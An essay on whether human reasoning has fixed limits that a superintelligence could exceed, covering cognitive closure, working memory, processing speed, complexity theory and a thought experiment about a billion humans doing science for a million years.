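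Hsu's best support comes from farming. Breeders have selected maize for its oil content for more than 100 generations, and the difference between the high-oil and low-oil strains is now about 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay nearly one a day. Breeding has taken these plants and animals far outside their original range, and Hsu predicts it could do the same for intelligence. But more oil or more eggs is only more of a product, while better reasoning requires many parts of the brain to work well together. Breeders also protect their animals from the consequences of selection, so a hen that lays every day doesn't have to find her own food or escape from foxes.

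The maize experiment also counts against the idea that evolution merely ran out of time. If breeders can shift a trait this far in 100 generations, natural selection could have made people much cleverer during the 7,500 generations before farming. It seems not to have done so, which suggests that greater intelligence led to few extra children or had drawbacks that outweighed the benefits. The more plausible version of Bostrom's view is therefore that evolution stopped because further gains in intelligence didn't help people reproduce overall. The drawbacks were largely the difficulties of feeding and giving birth to an ape with a large brain, so this version still leaves plenty of room for intelligence greater than ours.

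### From mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky makes a different argument, based on how little people differ in intelligence. He thinks the step from an average person to Einstein is tiny by any objective measure, because all humans have nearly the same brain, though we tend to imagine it as about as large as the step from a mouse to a chimpanzee. If he is right, an AI that reached the level of an average person might pass Einstein very soon afterwards.

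Neuron counts seem to support him. A mouse has about 75 million neurons, a human has about 85 billion, and a chimpanzee has perhaps a third as many as a human. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10%. If each step means 10% more neurons, it takes about 12 steps to get from a chimpanzee to a human and about 74 from a mouse to a human, whereas nearly everyone is within two or three steps of the human average.

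Other measures give a different answer. Scott Alexander (2017), in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, uses the encephalisation quotient, the ratio of an animal's brain size to the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. A chimpanzee's score is five times a mouse's and a human's is three times a chimpanzee's, so the first gap is larger as a ratio. If we subtract instead, the second gap is larger, at 5 points against 2. Differences in brain volume are also hard to interpret. In a sample of 46 men, volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, and Alexander points out that this spread is not much smaller than the gap between the smallest of these brains and a chimpanzee's.

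None of these is really a scale of intelligence. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but cows don't seem to be any cleverer, and brain size explains little of the variation in human IQ. So counting neurons can't show that Einstein was only slightly better at reasoning than an average person.

AI Impacts argues that the range of human intelligence is wide, based on differences in performance. The best researchers in a laboratory often produce at least ten times as much as the least productive. Chess programs took about forty years to go from weak player to world champion, and draughts programs took about as long to go from respectable amateur to the top. If the human range were a tiny part of the scale, the programs should have crossed it quickly. However, most of these examples are board games, and the differences between researchers may come as much from training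 and motivation as from intelligence.

Mutations can explain why people with nearly identical brains perform so differently. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and selection removes them only gradually, so some people always have more than others. This variation would exist whether improving on the best human brain were easy or almost impossible. AI Impacts says its analysis doesn't address how far intelligence could extend above the human level, and compares the case with running. Runners' bodies all have the same basic design, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners. Their times aren't evidence of how fast a horse or a car can go.

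Alexander draws a more hopeful inference from a wide range of human intelligence. If Einstein is as far above an average person as the average person is above a mouse, then evolution must have raised intelligence enormously in a few million years without redesigning the brain. Intelligence that grew so easily could probably grow further, as whales became enormous once their ancestors moved into the sea. But whales could grow because water supports their weight, and a larger brain would run into the energy and wiring problems that Fox describes. Alexander's inference is therefore more convincing for machines, which could keep adding hardware after a brain would have to stop growing.

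## The view that some questions are closed to the human mind

A mind greater than ours might not only think faster and notice more, but also understand things that no human ever could, as people understand electrons and monkeys don't. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), argued that there is an explanation of how the brain produces consciousness, and that it is probably quite simple, but that humans will never find it.

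He calls this kind of limit cognitive closure. A type of mind is closed to a theory if none of its ways of forming concepts could lead it to understand that theory. Armadillos, for example, are closed to elementary arithmetic. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry (2017) point out how strong this claim is. The obstacle has to lie in the mind itself. Our inability to see past the edge of the visible universe isn't closure, because an alien in our position couldn't see past it either. The obstacle also has to be permanent, which excludes problems that people only lack the time or money to solve.

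The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) recalled in his Dewey Lectures that forty years earlier he had drawn a similar distinction between problems, which human minds can solve, and mysteries, which they can't. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the same limit epistemic boundedness. In *The Brain and its Boundaries*, Daniel Dennett (1991) describes Fodor as holding that nobody gains a new concept by learning a language, so Aristotle was born with the concept of an aeroplane but never used it. If so, people have a fixed stock of concepts and could not grasp any truth that required a different one.

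Martin Rees, who made the comparison with chimpanzees that Deutsch was answering, wrote in Prospect that we may be as unaware of some important features of reality as a monkey is of the nature of stars. In another essay, quoted in Gizmodo's *Are there phenomena in the universe that will always be beyond human comprehension?*, he suggested that a unified theory of physics and a full understanding of consciousness might be beyond us.

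The argument behind all these views starts from biology. Minds depend on brains, and brains are evolved organs, like eyes and stomachs. Every such organ can do some things and not others, so the human mind must have limits too. Since the world wasn't made to fit the mind, there are probably some truths it can't grasp.

### From rats to people

Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, regards it as a truism that some questions are closed to the human mind. The genes that enable us to grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and he expects our genes to enable and limit thought in the same way. He says that rats can't learn a maze based on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept. In such a maze, a rat might have to turn right at the 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 7th and 11th junctions, and left at all the others. Chomsky mentions no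 experiment, but the claim is plausible, because a rat might memorise the first few turns but wouldn't know what to do at the 13th junction.

Many people would get lost in this maze too, but somebody could tell them that a prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. A ten-year-old could then work out which way to turn at the 13th junction, or the 1,013th. Language can give people concepts they would never get from running the maze, so we can't infer the limits of human understanding from what a rat fails to learn by training. Chomsky concedes something similar when he says that people lack the navigational abilities of ants and bees but can sometimes match them with instruments.

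Definitions have to start from concepts the listener already has, such as whole numbers and division. Fodor could say that some truths need concepts that nobody can build from the concepts humans have. The rat example neither rules this out nor supports it.

Even if human minds have limits, other minds may not be able to exceed them. For example, a universal computer can't solve the halting problem, but no other computer can either. McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some minds could solve it and others couldn't, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could solve it. Only relative closure would put humans below the maximum, and the biological argument doesn't establish that we have limits of this kind.

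Chomsky has another reason to expect that some questions are closed to us, which he takes from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. People often find a good theory from very little evidence, and Peirce thought they could do so only because the mind considers a narrow range of hypotheses. Every learner does have to favour some hypotheses over others, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, but it can do so without excluding the rest, as Solomonoff induction does. Chomsky allows for this when he says that some ideas may be completely inaccessible and others just too remote for us to reach in practice. Failing to reach a remote idea is a problem of learning efficiency, and a faster or more patient mind might succeed.

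An organ can do things it didn't evolve to do. Steven Novella points out in *Peak Intelligence* (NeuroLogica Blog, 2019) that our hands didn't evolve to play the piano. Rees himself thinks it remarkable that brains adapted to the African savanna can cope with quantum theory and cosmology.

### Why consciousness might be closed

Besides the general argument, McGinn gave one specific to consciousness. He assumed that some natural property of the brain makes it conscious, because the alternative was a miracle, and then considered how people might discover that property.

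People could try to explain consciousness through introspection, but a person who looks inward finds pains and colours, and nothing that explains how her neurons produce them. McGinn thought no amount of practice would change this. They could also study the brain, but a surgeon can see a living brain's shape and colour, not what the patient is experiencing. Our senses show us objects arranged in space, and McGinn couldn't imagine any arrangement that would make it clear why the brain was conscious.

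Scientists do discover things they can't see, such as molecules. But McGinn thought that people form the concept of a molecule by imagining a smaller version of an ordinary object, and that smaller versions of what we see in the brain would be no more help in explaining consciousness. He also thought that physical observations only ever require physical explanations. Someone explaining why a neuron fired, for example, would cite chemical and electrical causes and never need to mention consciousness or whatever produces it.

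McGinn also argued that if we knew how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, we would know what that experience is like. He believed that humans can't know this, so he concluded that we can't have a complete theory of consciousness. Dennett objected that McGinn had simply assumed that humans can't know what echolocation is like.

McGinn's account of how people form concepts is too narrow. In quantum mechanics, physicists describe a pair of particles with a wave function that depends on six coordinates, three for each particle. This concept comes from mathematics, not from imagining a smaller version of something people have seen, and McGinn accepted that mathematical concepts don't seem to depend on perception or introspection. He thought a mind that formed all its concepts this way, as God's might, could perhaps solve the problem of consciousness. But physicists combine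 mathematics with observation, and McGinn gave no good reason why people who study the brain couldn't do the same. Researchers can also combine introspection with perception by asking people what they feel while recording their brain activity. McGinn could reply that this produces only correlations. That may be true so far, but it doesn't show that no future theory could explain them.

McGinn wrote that explaining consciousness would need a level of description between experience and the physical brain. Dennett replied that cognitive scientists were already working at such a level, that of software, and he thought a suitable theory was taking shape. But in *Too hard for our kind of mind*, published in the London Review of Books, Fodor wrote that the more we understand about how brains could reason, the less we see what their reasoning has to do with consciousness. He took no position on whether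 the problem was too hard for humans. According to *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* (Arias Domínguez, 2019), McGinn acknowledged that his thesis was an intuition and not strictly an argument.

Even if McGinn is right that humans can't solve the problem of consciousness, his best-known example of a human limit, it isn't clear that a superintelligence would do any better. He wrote that our descendants would still fail to solve it, however large their frontal lobes became, as long as they formed their concepts of the world through perception and introspection. He left open whether consciousness was absolutely closed, meaning closed to every mind, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it was.

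### Asking a question without understanding the answer

Dennett was unimpressed by the comparison with monkeys. A monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, so it "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People do understand the questions about consciousness. He wanted McGinn to name a real creature that definitely could understand a question but not its answer.

McGinn imagined a mind that works as the philosopher David Hume thought ours does, with ideas that are always copies of things it has perceived. This mind could notice that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls when it gets hotter, and wonder why, but it could never understand the answer because it couldn't form the concept of a molecule. Such a mind seems possible, so being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer.

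Real examples are harder to find. McGinn mentioned children, who can often see a problem long before they could follow the solution, but children outgrow this limit. A better example might be an adult with a severe intellectual disability who asks where the sun goes at night but could never follow the explanation. If such people exist, they are the example Dennett needs. But Deutsch already accepts that severe brain damage can put a person below the threshold for universality, and the example doesn't show that anyone above it can ask a question whose answer they could never understand.

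Dennett also used Chomsky's and Fodor's views against them. Both say that people can understand an unlimited number of sentences, and Dennett asked why these wouldn't include the sentences that state the solution to the problem of consciousness. But recognising a sentence as grammatical is much easier than understanding it. Any English speaker can tell that "the manifold admits a spin structure" is a proper sentence, but few know what it means. A mathematician could teach them the words, whereas if closure is real, the sentences that explain consciousness might contain words that nobody could teach us.

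Dennett's point about the monkey can also support the other side. A mind that lacks the concepts for an answer may also lack the concepts for the question. Chomsky expects this to be true of us, and says a different kind of mind might recognise the right questions where we can't even formulate them. If so, our failure to think of a question that is clearly closed to us is weak evidence that none exists, since a rat couldn't think of one either. But the same reasoning makes consciousness a less likely example of a closed question. If minds that can't understand an answer usually can't ask the question either, our ability to ask how the brain produces consciousness is some reason to think we could understand the answer.

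### Having a theory and finding it intuitive

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn confused two kinds of understanding. One is having a true and coherent theory of part of the world, and the other is being able to grasp a theory intuitively. Someone could have either without the other. For example, Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes around the Earth, is easy to grasp but false.

Quantum mechanics may be an example of the reverse. According to the theory, a particle can be in a superposition, which Vlerick and Boudry describe as being in two places at the same time. Perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive, but physicists can use Schrödinger's equation, which governs how such states change, to predict what particles will do. If the theory is true, people have a true theory of these particles even if it never makes sense to them. Our intuitions may also improve. Vlerick and Boudry quote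 a remark that it once seemed just as absurd that the Earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space.

They argue that McGinn showed at most that we could never intuitively grasp the theory of consciousness, but concluded that we could never have it. This criticism is fair to his later book, which describes heads spinning in confusion, but less fair to his 1989 paper, where the argument about molecules concerns which theories people can form at all. That argument fails instead because people can form concepts in more ways than McGinn allowed.

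Rees makes a similar distinction between computing something and comprehending it. He imagines a computer that finds a recipe for a material that superconducts, or carries electricity without resistance, at room temperature. People could follow the recipe without knowing why it worked. This would be a more serious failure of understanding than our discomfort with superposition, because they would have no theory at all. For Egan and Deutsch to be right that humans can understand anything, people must be able to have the theory, but it doesn't have to feel natural to everyone. An alien that found superposition as obvious as a falling cup might do physics faster than we do, but it wouldn't necessarily know any physics that we couldn't learn.

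The same distinction helps with Chomsky's main historical example. Galileo and his successors thought that understanding nature meant describing it as a machine whose parts push one another. Newton then proposed a force of gravity that acted across empty space, though he himself called the idea of such action "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. In Chomsky's view, scientists never solved this problem, but lowered their aim from understanding the world to understanding theories about it. The philosopher John Locke had concluded that people would never have a true science of matter. Chomsky thinks this was reasonable, but McGinn says that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

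Both can be right, because Chomsky means that we still can't picture how gravity works as a machine, while McGinn means that physics has succeeded anyway. Einstein's theory of 1915 even does without action at a distance, the feature Newton disliked. In this theory, gravity is a curvature of space and time, and changes in it spread no faster than light, though Newton might not have found this any more intuitive.

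### What would show that a question is closed

To show that a question is closed to humans but not to every mind, we would have to establish that it has an answer, that some possible mind could understand the answer, and that no human could, even with language, computers and unlimited time. We can come close to this with rats and prime numbers because we know the answer and can watch the rats fail. Nobody can observe human minds from a similar position. *The limits of thought and the mind-body problem* suggests that if we could work out our limits using our own minds, we could set aside the problems beyond them. But Vlerick and Boudry point out that this would mean ruling out every possible future science as well as today's.

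A long history of failure doesn't prove that a question is closed to the human mind. Chomsky recalls that in 1927 Bertrand Russell wrote that chemical laws couldn't at present be reduced to physical ones. Soon afterwards, quantum theory changed physics so much that the two subjects could be unified. Steady progress wouldn't prove that no questions are closed, either. Novella expects science to slow down gradually as problems get harder, without ever reaching a point where it stops.

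None of the proposed examples meets all three conditions. McGinn assumed that the problem of consciousness has an answer, but he left open whether any mind could understand it and didn't rule out that humans could. Erhan Demircioğlu, in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, argues that McGinn's reasons for thinking the problem is closed to us would rule out any natural solution. Rees's example, a unified theory of physics, is unfinished, but nobody has shown that humans can't finish it. Chomsky regards free will as a mystery, while McGinn wrote in 1989 that the concept was incoherent and there was no hidden answer to find. By 1993 McGinn had added free will to his list of closed problems, which suggests that philosophers can't reliably tell whether a question is closed to us or rests on an incoherent concept.

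Better evidence might come from meeting a greater mind. Suppose its answers were correct whenever we could check them, but no human could follow its explanations even after decades of patient teaching. Deutsch could still say that we needed more time or a better teacher, but he would sound less convincing with each decade. Until something like this happens, closure remains only a possibility, though even its critics accept that it is one. Dennett agrees that some things may be beyond us forever, and Vlerick and Boudry say they haven't ruled this out.

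## What a person can compute by following rules

Some of Egan's critics say that humans are far from being Turing-complete abstract reasoners. Strictly, no laptop is Turing-complete either, because no real machine has unlimited memory. A looser definition requires only a set of instructions that can simulate a Turing machine. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* uses this definition and reports that the cognitive scientists Gallistel and King have argued convincingly that the brain meets it.

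The criticism is more interesting as a claim about practice. Without paper, people can keep track of very little, and they take abstract steps slowly and make mistakes. Experiments can test this claim, unlike claims about closed questions.

### How much a person can hold in mind

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that working memory holds seven items, plus or minus two, as *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) recounts. An item can be a "chunk", a familiar group that a person treats as one thing. The digits 1, 9, 4, 5 are four items to a small child but one item, a date, to most adults.

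In 2001, Nelson Cowan reviewed later experiments and lowered the figure to about four. He relied on tasks that stop people from grouping items or silently repeating them. In one kind of task, a screen shows coloured squares for a fraction of a second, then shows them again, sometimes with one colour changed. People rarely miss a change among three squares but do steadily worse as the number rises.

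Relating items to one another is harder than storing them. Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested this with statistical interactions. If coffee improves exam marks more for students who slept badly, there is a two-way interaction between coffee and sleep. If that difference is larger in morning exams than in afternoon ones, the interaction is three-way, and a fourth variable, such as the student's age, could change the pattern again. To understand such an interaction, a person has to consider the variables together.

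The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland (2005). They saw bar graphs with an incomplete description of the interaction and had to complete it to match the graphs. They were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and did no better than chance with five.

Yet anyone can calculate a five-way interaction by following a rule. If each variable has two values, there are 32 bars. The person labels each variable's values 0 and 1, adds up the 16 bars with an even number of 1s, and subtracts the other 16. A result of zero means there is no five-way interaction. A twelve-year-old could do this in a few minutes with a pencil, although she wouldn't see what the answer meant. So the experiment found a limit on what people can grasp at once, but they can compute far beyond that limit on paper.

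### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that people act on information at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is enough to choose between two equally likely options. They counted only differences that matter to the task. In typing, for example, the choice of key matters but the force of the keystroke doesn't. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the rate as how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can remove each second.

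An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Expert typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

People are also slow at taking in information, so slow fingers don't explain the limit. In one record-breaking solution of a Rubik's cube, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds and then solved it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion who recalled 1,467 binary digits after studying them for five minutes took in only 4.9 bits a second. Most of the other activities that Zheng and Meister list run at between 5 and 50 bits a second. They estimate that the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. Nobody has explained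 why so little of this affects what people do.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from two other neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They argue that the figure seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they think handles most of the information. Their objection matters less here because following an unfamiliar rule is deliberate.

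A person can think a great deal while producing little output. A chess player who spends a minute choosing among 32 legal moves produces five bits in that minute, however deeply she thinks. But the figure of 10 bits a second is still useful for estimating how fast Turing's clerk can work. The table for the adding machine has eight entries, so picking one takes at most 3 bits, and 10 bits a second would allow about three steps a second. With time for writing, one step a second is a reasonable estimate.

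### The human Turing machine

In *The human Turing machine*, Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) proposed a theory of how the brain strings such steps together. Within each step, huge numbers of neurons work in parallel, for example to recognise a digit. Their results feed a slow system that chooses one action at a time. In this system, groups of neurons accumulate evidence for competing actions until one action wins out. That action changes what the person perceives or remembers, and the cycle starts again. Someone doing long multiplication might see a 7 and an 8, recall 56, write the 6 and carry the 5.

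Dehaene had earlier traced part of this picture to Turing's analysis of the clerk, in lecture slides from the Collège de France (2006).

In *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations*, Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues (2013) went on to model circuits of neurons that could assign a value to a variable, such as x = 5, retrieve it later, and compare it with another value. The model handled simplified arithmetic and puzzles about stacking blocks. This is evidence that neurons could carry out these operations, but neither paper measured how many steps a person can perform in sequence.

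Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with programs in replay*, came closer to measuring it. They spent two days teaching participants to link each of 12 pictures to one of six operations on a cartoon face. Some operations changed a feature, such as replacing a crown with a fedora. Others checked a feature to decide which picture came next. On the third day, participants saw a picture and a face, and had up to 20 seconds to run the resulting program in their heads. Each program was new to them and had three or four steps.

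People did better than chance, but they took longer and made more mistakes on longer programs. When they only had to recall the operation linked to a single picture, they were right about 94% of the time. If every step succeeded at that rate, independently of the others, people would complete three steps correctly 83% of the time and four steps 78% of the time. So people can run an unfamiliar program in their heads, as a universal computer must, but their accuracy was already falling at four steps.

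The researchers also recorded brain activity. On trials that participants answered correctly, patterns linked to successive steps of the program followed one another about 80 milliseconds apart. The brain may therefore try out sequences of steps much faster than a person can deliberately work through them.

### Slow steps and wrong steps

Writing things down on paper removes most of the memory problem, but people are still slow and make mistakes. Ralph Merkle estimated in 1989 that the brain performs between 10^12 and 10^15 logical operations a second, according to *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers*. A person doing one operation a second by hand would need about 32 million years to simulate one second of thought at the top of this range. An hour of thought would take more than eight times the age of the universe. A computer that does a billion operations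 a second would simulate the same second of thought in under 12 days.

If the notebook recorded a single digit for each of 10^14 synapses, on sheets that, like those of Turing's clerk, hold 1,500 digits each, it would need 67 billion sheets. If each sheet were a tenth of a millimetre thick, the stack would be about 6,700 kilometres high.

Mistakes make long calculations unreliable if nobody checks the steps. If a person gets each step right 99.9% of the time, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. For 10,000 steps, it is about 1 in 22,000. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by the school method takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications, so a person who worked through them once would spend nearly three hours and almost certainly get the wrong answer.

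But she can do each step three times and accept the answer that comes up at least twice. A step then fails only if at least two of the three tries are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³, or about 3 in a million. The chance of getting all 10,000 steps right rises to about 97%, and the multiplications now take a little over eight hours.

| Number of steps | One try at each step | Majority of three tries | Majority of five tries |
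|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.7% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045% | 97% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 5% | 99% |

Even a computation of 10^15 steps would have a 99.8% chance of success if the person tried each step 13 times. The repetition would lengthen the work from 32 million years to about 410 million, so slowness is a far bigger obstacle than error.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. Someone who believes that 7 times 8 is 54 will make the same mistake on every try, so her wrong answer will win the vote. Several people checking one another would catch this, unless they all learned the mistake from the same textbook. Somebody also has to count the votes correctly and keep track of the current step in the calculation.

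### Following a rule and finding one

Repeating a step works because the rule determines the right answer and people usually get it. Repetition doesn't help them find a rule that nobody has thought of. The academics who failed with five variables could have calculated the interaction, but only if somebody had told them which bars to add and which to subtract.

Complexity theory helps explain why finding a solution can be so much harder than following one. Computability theory is about whether a machine could solve a problem in any finite time, while complexity theory is about how fast the time grows as the problem gets bigger. Researchers usually call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square, and inefficient if it grows exponentially, as when each extra digit doubles the work. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers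 Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the difference to that between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

Most people can work out 43 × 37 as (40 + 3)(40 − 3), which is 1,600 − 9, or 1,591. They take much longer to find the prime factors if they start with only 1,591. Multiplying two 100-digit primes takes about 10,000 steps, but factoring the product by trying every possible divisor would take about 10^100. The best known method for ordinary computers is faster but still inefficient.

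Finding a proof seems similar. Kurt Gödel pointed out in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann that a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of a given length by checking every string of symbols of that length. If each symbol is a 0 or a 1 and the length is 1,000, there are 2^1,000 strings, and the stars would burn out long before any machine could check them all. But checking a given proof is quick. The P versus NP problem is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly also has an efficient method for finding them. Nearly all complexity theorists assume the answer is no, but nobody has proved it.

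If they are right, a person with a notebook could follow any proof of reasonable length but might never find one by searching. The same would apply to a superintelligence, so the theory gives no reason to rank humans below it. Aaronson sees no reason to think that people can solve the hardest problems of this kind efficiently, and says that computers are better than people at factoring.

Minds can still differ in how well they find shortcuts. A person asked to put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes, with at most one in each, sees at once that there is one pigeon too many. Aaronson reported that the standard programs of the time, given the same problem as a logical formula, would try arrangements for an exponential number of steps. A greater mind might see the answers to our unsolved problems as quickly as we see the answer to this one.

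Speed is a poor substitute for this ability. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) offered a simulated Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster as a clear example of superintelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied that a constant speed-up helps little in an exponential search, such as the search for a scientific theory. If each extra bit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, a thousandfold speed-up lets the search cover theories only about ten bits longer. Aaronson answered that his simulated Einstein would already have the real Einstein's talent for shortcuts, and the extra speed would multiply it. This is a good answer, but it depends on the talent already being there. Extra time works like extra speed, so Egan's patient human gains a lot from it only if she has some idea where to look.

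### The Chinese room and the ants

Some critics of Egan's notebook argument say that a person who simulates a superintelligence step by step wouldn't understand it. They compare this person to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. The man knows no Chinese, but he follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that people outside take him for a native speaker. Searle concluded that following a program isn't enough for understanding.

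A common answer to Searle is that the whole system, including the man, the rules and the paper, understands Chinese. Even if this is right, it doesn't help Egan, who said that *we* could come to grips with the aliens' ideas. In principle, a reader who could never invent the plot of an Egan novel could write one by simulating Egan's brain neuron by neuron, but we wouldn't say that she had his imagination.

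But people can also use a notebook as a student does, writing down the intermediate results of a long proof and coming to see why each one follows. This is the more natural reading of Egan's example, since the aliens are willing to explain themselves, and the Chinese room is no objection to it. Striepe's objection still applies, because some ideas may not break into pieces that fit in working memory. Chunking helps, because a concept takes up only one place in working memory once a student has mastered it. The academics in Halford's experiment had no chance to build new concepts this way, so their failure with five variables doesn't show what years of study could achieve. However, useful chunks may not exist for every idea.

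Another objection is that an ant colony would qualify too. The table for Minsky's small universal machine has only 28 entries. If somebody could get a colony to follow this table, using scent marks on the ground as the tape, the colony could in principle run any program, including a simulation of a human mind. It is hard to believe the ants would then understand us.

This objection is better than the one about earthworms because the colony in it can compute. Like a new laptop, the colony would be universal without being able to explain anything. Egan could answer that a person can read the table, ask what it is for, and use part of it to solve a different problem, while the ants can't. That difference is real, but it makes his argument depend on those abilities and very little on Turing completeness.

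Complexity theory also bears on the Chinese room. Aaronson imagines a table that lists every possible conversation of up to 10^20 bits, with a suitable reply at each point. The table is finite, so a computer could in principle hold a convincing conversation just by looking up replies. But the table would have about 2^(10^20) entries. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) points out that even a table for modest conversations wouldn't fit in the observable universe. Since people can converse, their minds must work in some other way.

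Some of Searle's critics say that his room seems mindless because we picture something like this table. They argue that a program small enough to exist would need ways to represent concepts, learn and reason, and so might understand what it said. Aaronson finds this reply interesting but declines to endorse it. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) objects that the room is impossible, because no person could search an exponentially large table fast enough to pass for a Chinese speaker. This is a good objection to the table, but Searle's argument needs only a set of rules, which could be a compact program, though a person following it by hand would still answer slowly.

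The delay is also the main problem with simulating a greater mind by hand. If the mind runs on a compact program, the person is slower by a fixed factor, such as 10^15. Complexity theorists usually ignore fixed factors, because they don't grow with the size of the problem. So the theory doesn't contradict Egan, but at that factor the person would need 32 million years to simulate each second of thought, which makes his method useless in practice.

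### Shortcuts through the world

The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram argues in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) that brains are for reducing large amounts of sensory data to a few decisions about what to do next, not for general computation. He thinks limited working memory is one reason people can't generally run code in their heads.

Wolfram's argument depends on what he calls computational irreducibility, the lack of a shortcut for finding the result of a process. A person can work out what day of the week it will be in a million days without counting them, because a million divided by seven leaves a remainder of one. If today is Wednesday, that day will be a Thursday. But many processes seem to have no such shortcut. One of Wolfram's best-known examples, Rule 30, starts with a row of white squares with one black square in the middle, and builds new rows underneath.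 Each new square has the same colour as the square above and to its left, unless either of the next two squares to the right in that row is black, when it has the opposite colour. Nobody knows a much quicker way to find the colour of the middle square in the millionth row than to work through the rows above, which would take a person about 16,000 years at one square a second.

Wolfram holds that any irreducible system also contains "pockets of reducibility", regular features that we can predict without following every step. For example, we can predict tomorrow's tide without tracking every molecule of water. Brains survive by exploiting these pockets, and science progresses by finding more of them. On this account, a person's weakness at running programs is poor evidence of how well she reasons, because most of her reasoning consists of avoiding running them.

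Wolfram also thinks better minds are possible. He expects a bigger brain to hold more pockets of reducibility in mind at once and to climb higher on what he calls towers of abstraction, where concepts are built from other concepts. It could also combine knowledge from more fields, and so notice analogies that no single human knows enough to see. But he says that any finite brain would eventually meet irreducible processes it could not handle.

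He is less clear about whether a bigger brain would have ideas that humans couldn't follow. He suspects that some abstractions require more mental ability as well as more education, but in his experience most higher abstractions don't feel fundamentally different once understood. Some programming ideas that seemed obscure when he began developing his own computer language four decades ago are now familiar, and he says that people need only education to learn them. His expectations about bigger brains are informed guesses, based largely on artificial neural networks and his own experience. Still, they suggest that asking how many of the world's shortcuts people could find, given much more time and many more colleagues, is a better test of human limits than measuring how accurately a person can follow a rule table.

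## A billion humans doing science for a million years

Suppose a billion people do nothing but science for a million years. They are as clever as people are now, they keep good records, and no war or plague interrupts them. If a superintelligence could still discover things that they couldn't, then human reasoning falls short of the maximum in a way that more time can't fix. If it couldn't, its only advantage would be making the same discoveries sooner.

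### What the billion may use

With only pencils and paper, the billion people would soon be limited by how slowly they calculate. If each did one step of arithmetic a second, together they would match a single computer that does a billion steps a second. In a million years they would do about 3 × 10^22 steps, a tenth of the arithmetic used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Banning computers would therefore mainly demonstrate the undisputed fact that people calculate slowly.

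The thought experiment has to assume that people's genes stay the same, because it is about what humans with our present genes could understand. A million years is about 40,000 generations, and maize breeders took oil content far outside its original range in little more than 100 generations. People who selected or edited their genes for intelligence might have very different minds within 10,000 years.

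Building an AI raises the same problem sooner. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he expects superintelligence by 2030. If he is right, a billion researchers could build one in the first few years and rely on its answers for the rest of the million. The experiment would then show that people can engineer such a system, but not how far their own reasoning can go. A fairer rule is that computers may calculate, search and store, but people must propose the theories and understand the explanations. Some cases are hard to classify under this rule. AlphaFold probably would not be allowed, because it learned patterns in protein structures that nobody had noticed.

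Under this rule, Egan and Deutsch should expect the billion humans to reach any explanation that a greater mind could reach. LeCun's view implies that they would all have the same blind spots, so adding people wouldn't help them find a pattern that none of them could see, though instruments might. Chollet would presumably expect them to learn nearly everything their evidence allowed, so their progress would depend mostly on their experiments. Yudkowsky, who thinks that better minds help more than additional ones, would expect a better-designed mind to overtake them with a tiny fraction of the effort. On McGinn's view, they would understand consciousness no better after a million years than they did at the start.

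### The size of the effort

A billion people doing science for a million years would do 10^15 person-years of research. UNESCO counted the equivalent of nearly nine million full-time researchers in 2018. Even if the world had had ten million in every year of the past century, which is far too many, they would have done a billion person-years of research. The billion people would match that in their first year and do a million times as much by the end. About 100 billion people have ever been born. Even if they had lived for 50 years on average, which is too generous, their lives would add up to 5 × 10^12 years, and the billion would spend 200 times as long on science.

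The length of the experiment matters as well as the number of people, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A million years is about 28,600 successive careers of 35 years. Modern science is about 400 years old, which is between 11 and 12 such careers. If von Neumann was one in a billion, as Hsu guesses, there would be about one person like him alive at any time, so such people would seldom meet, but there would be about 28,600 of them over the whole period.

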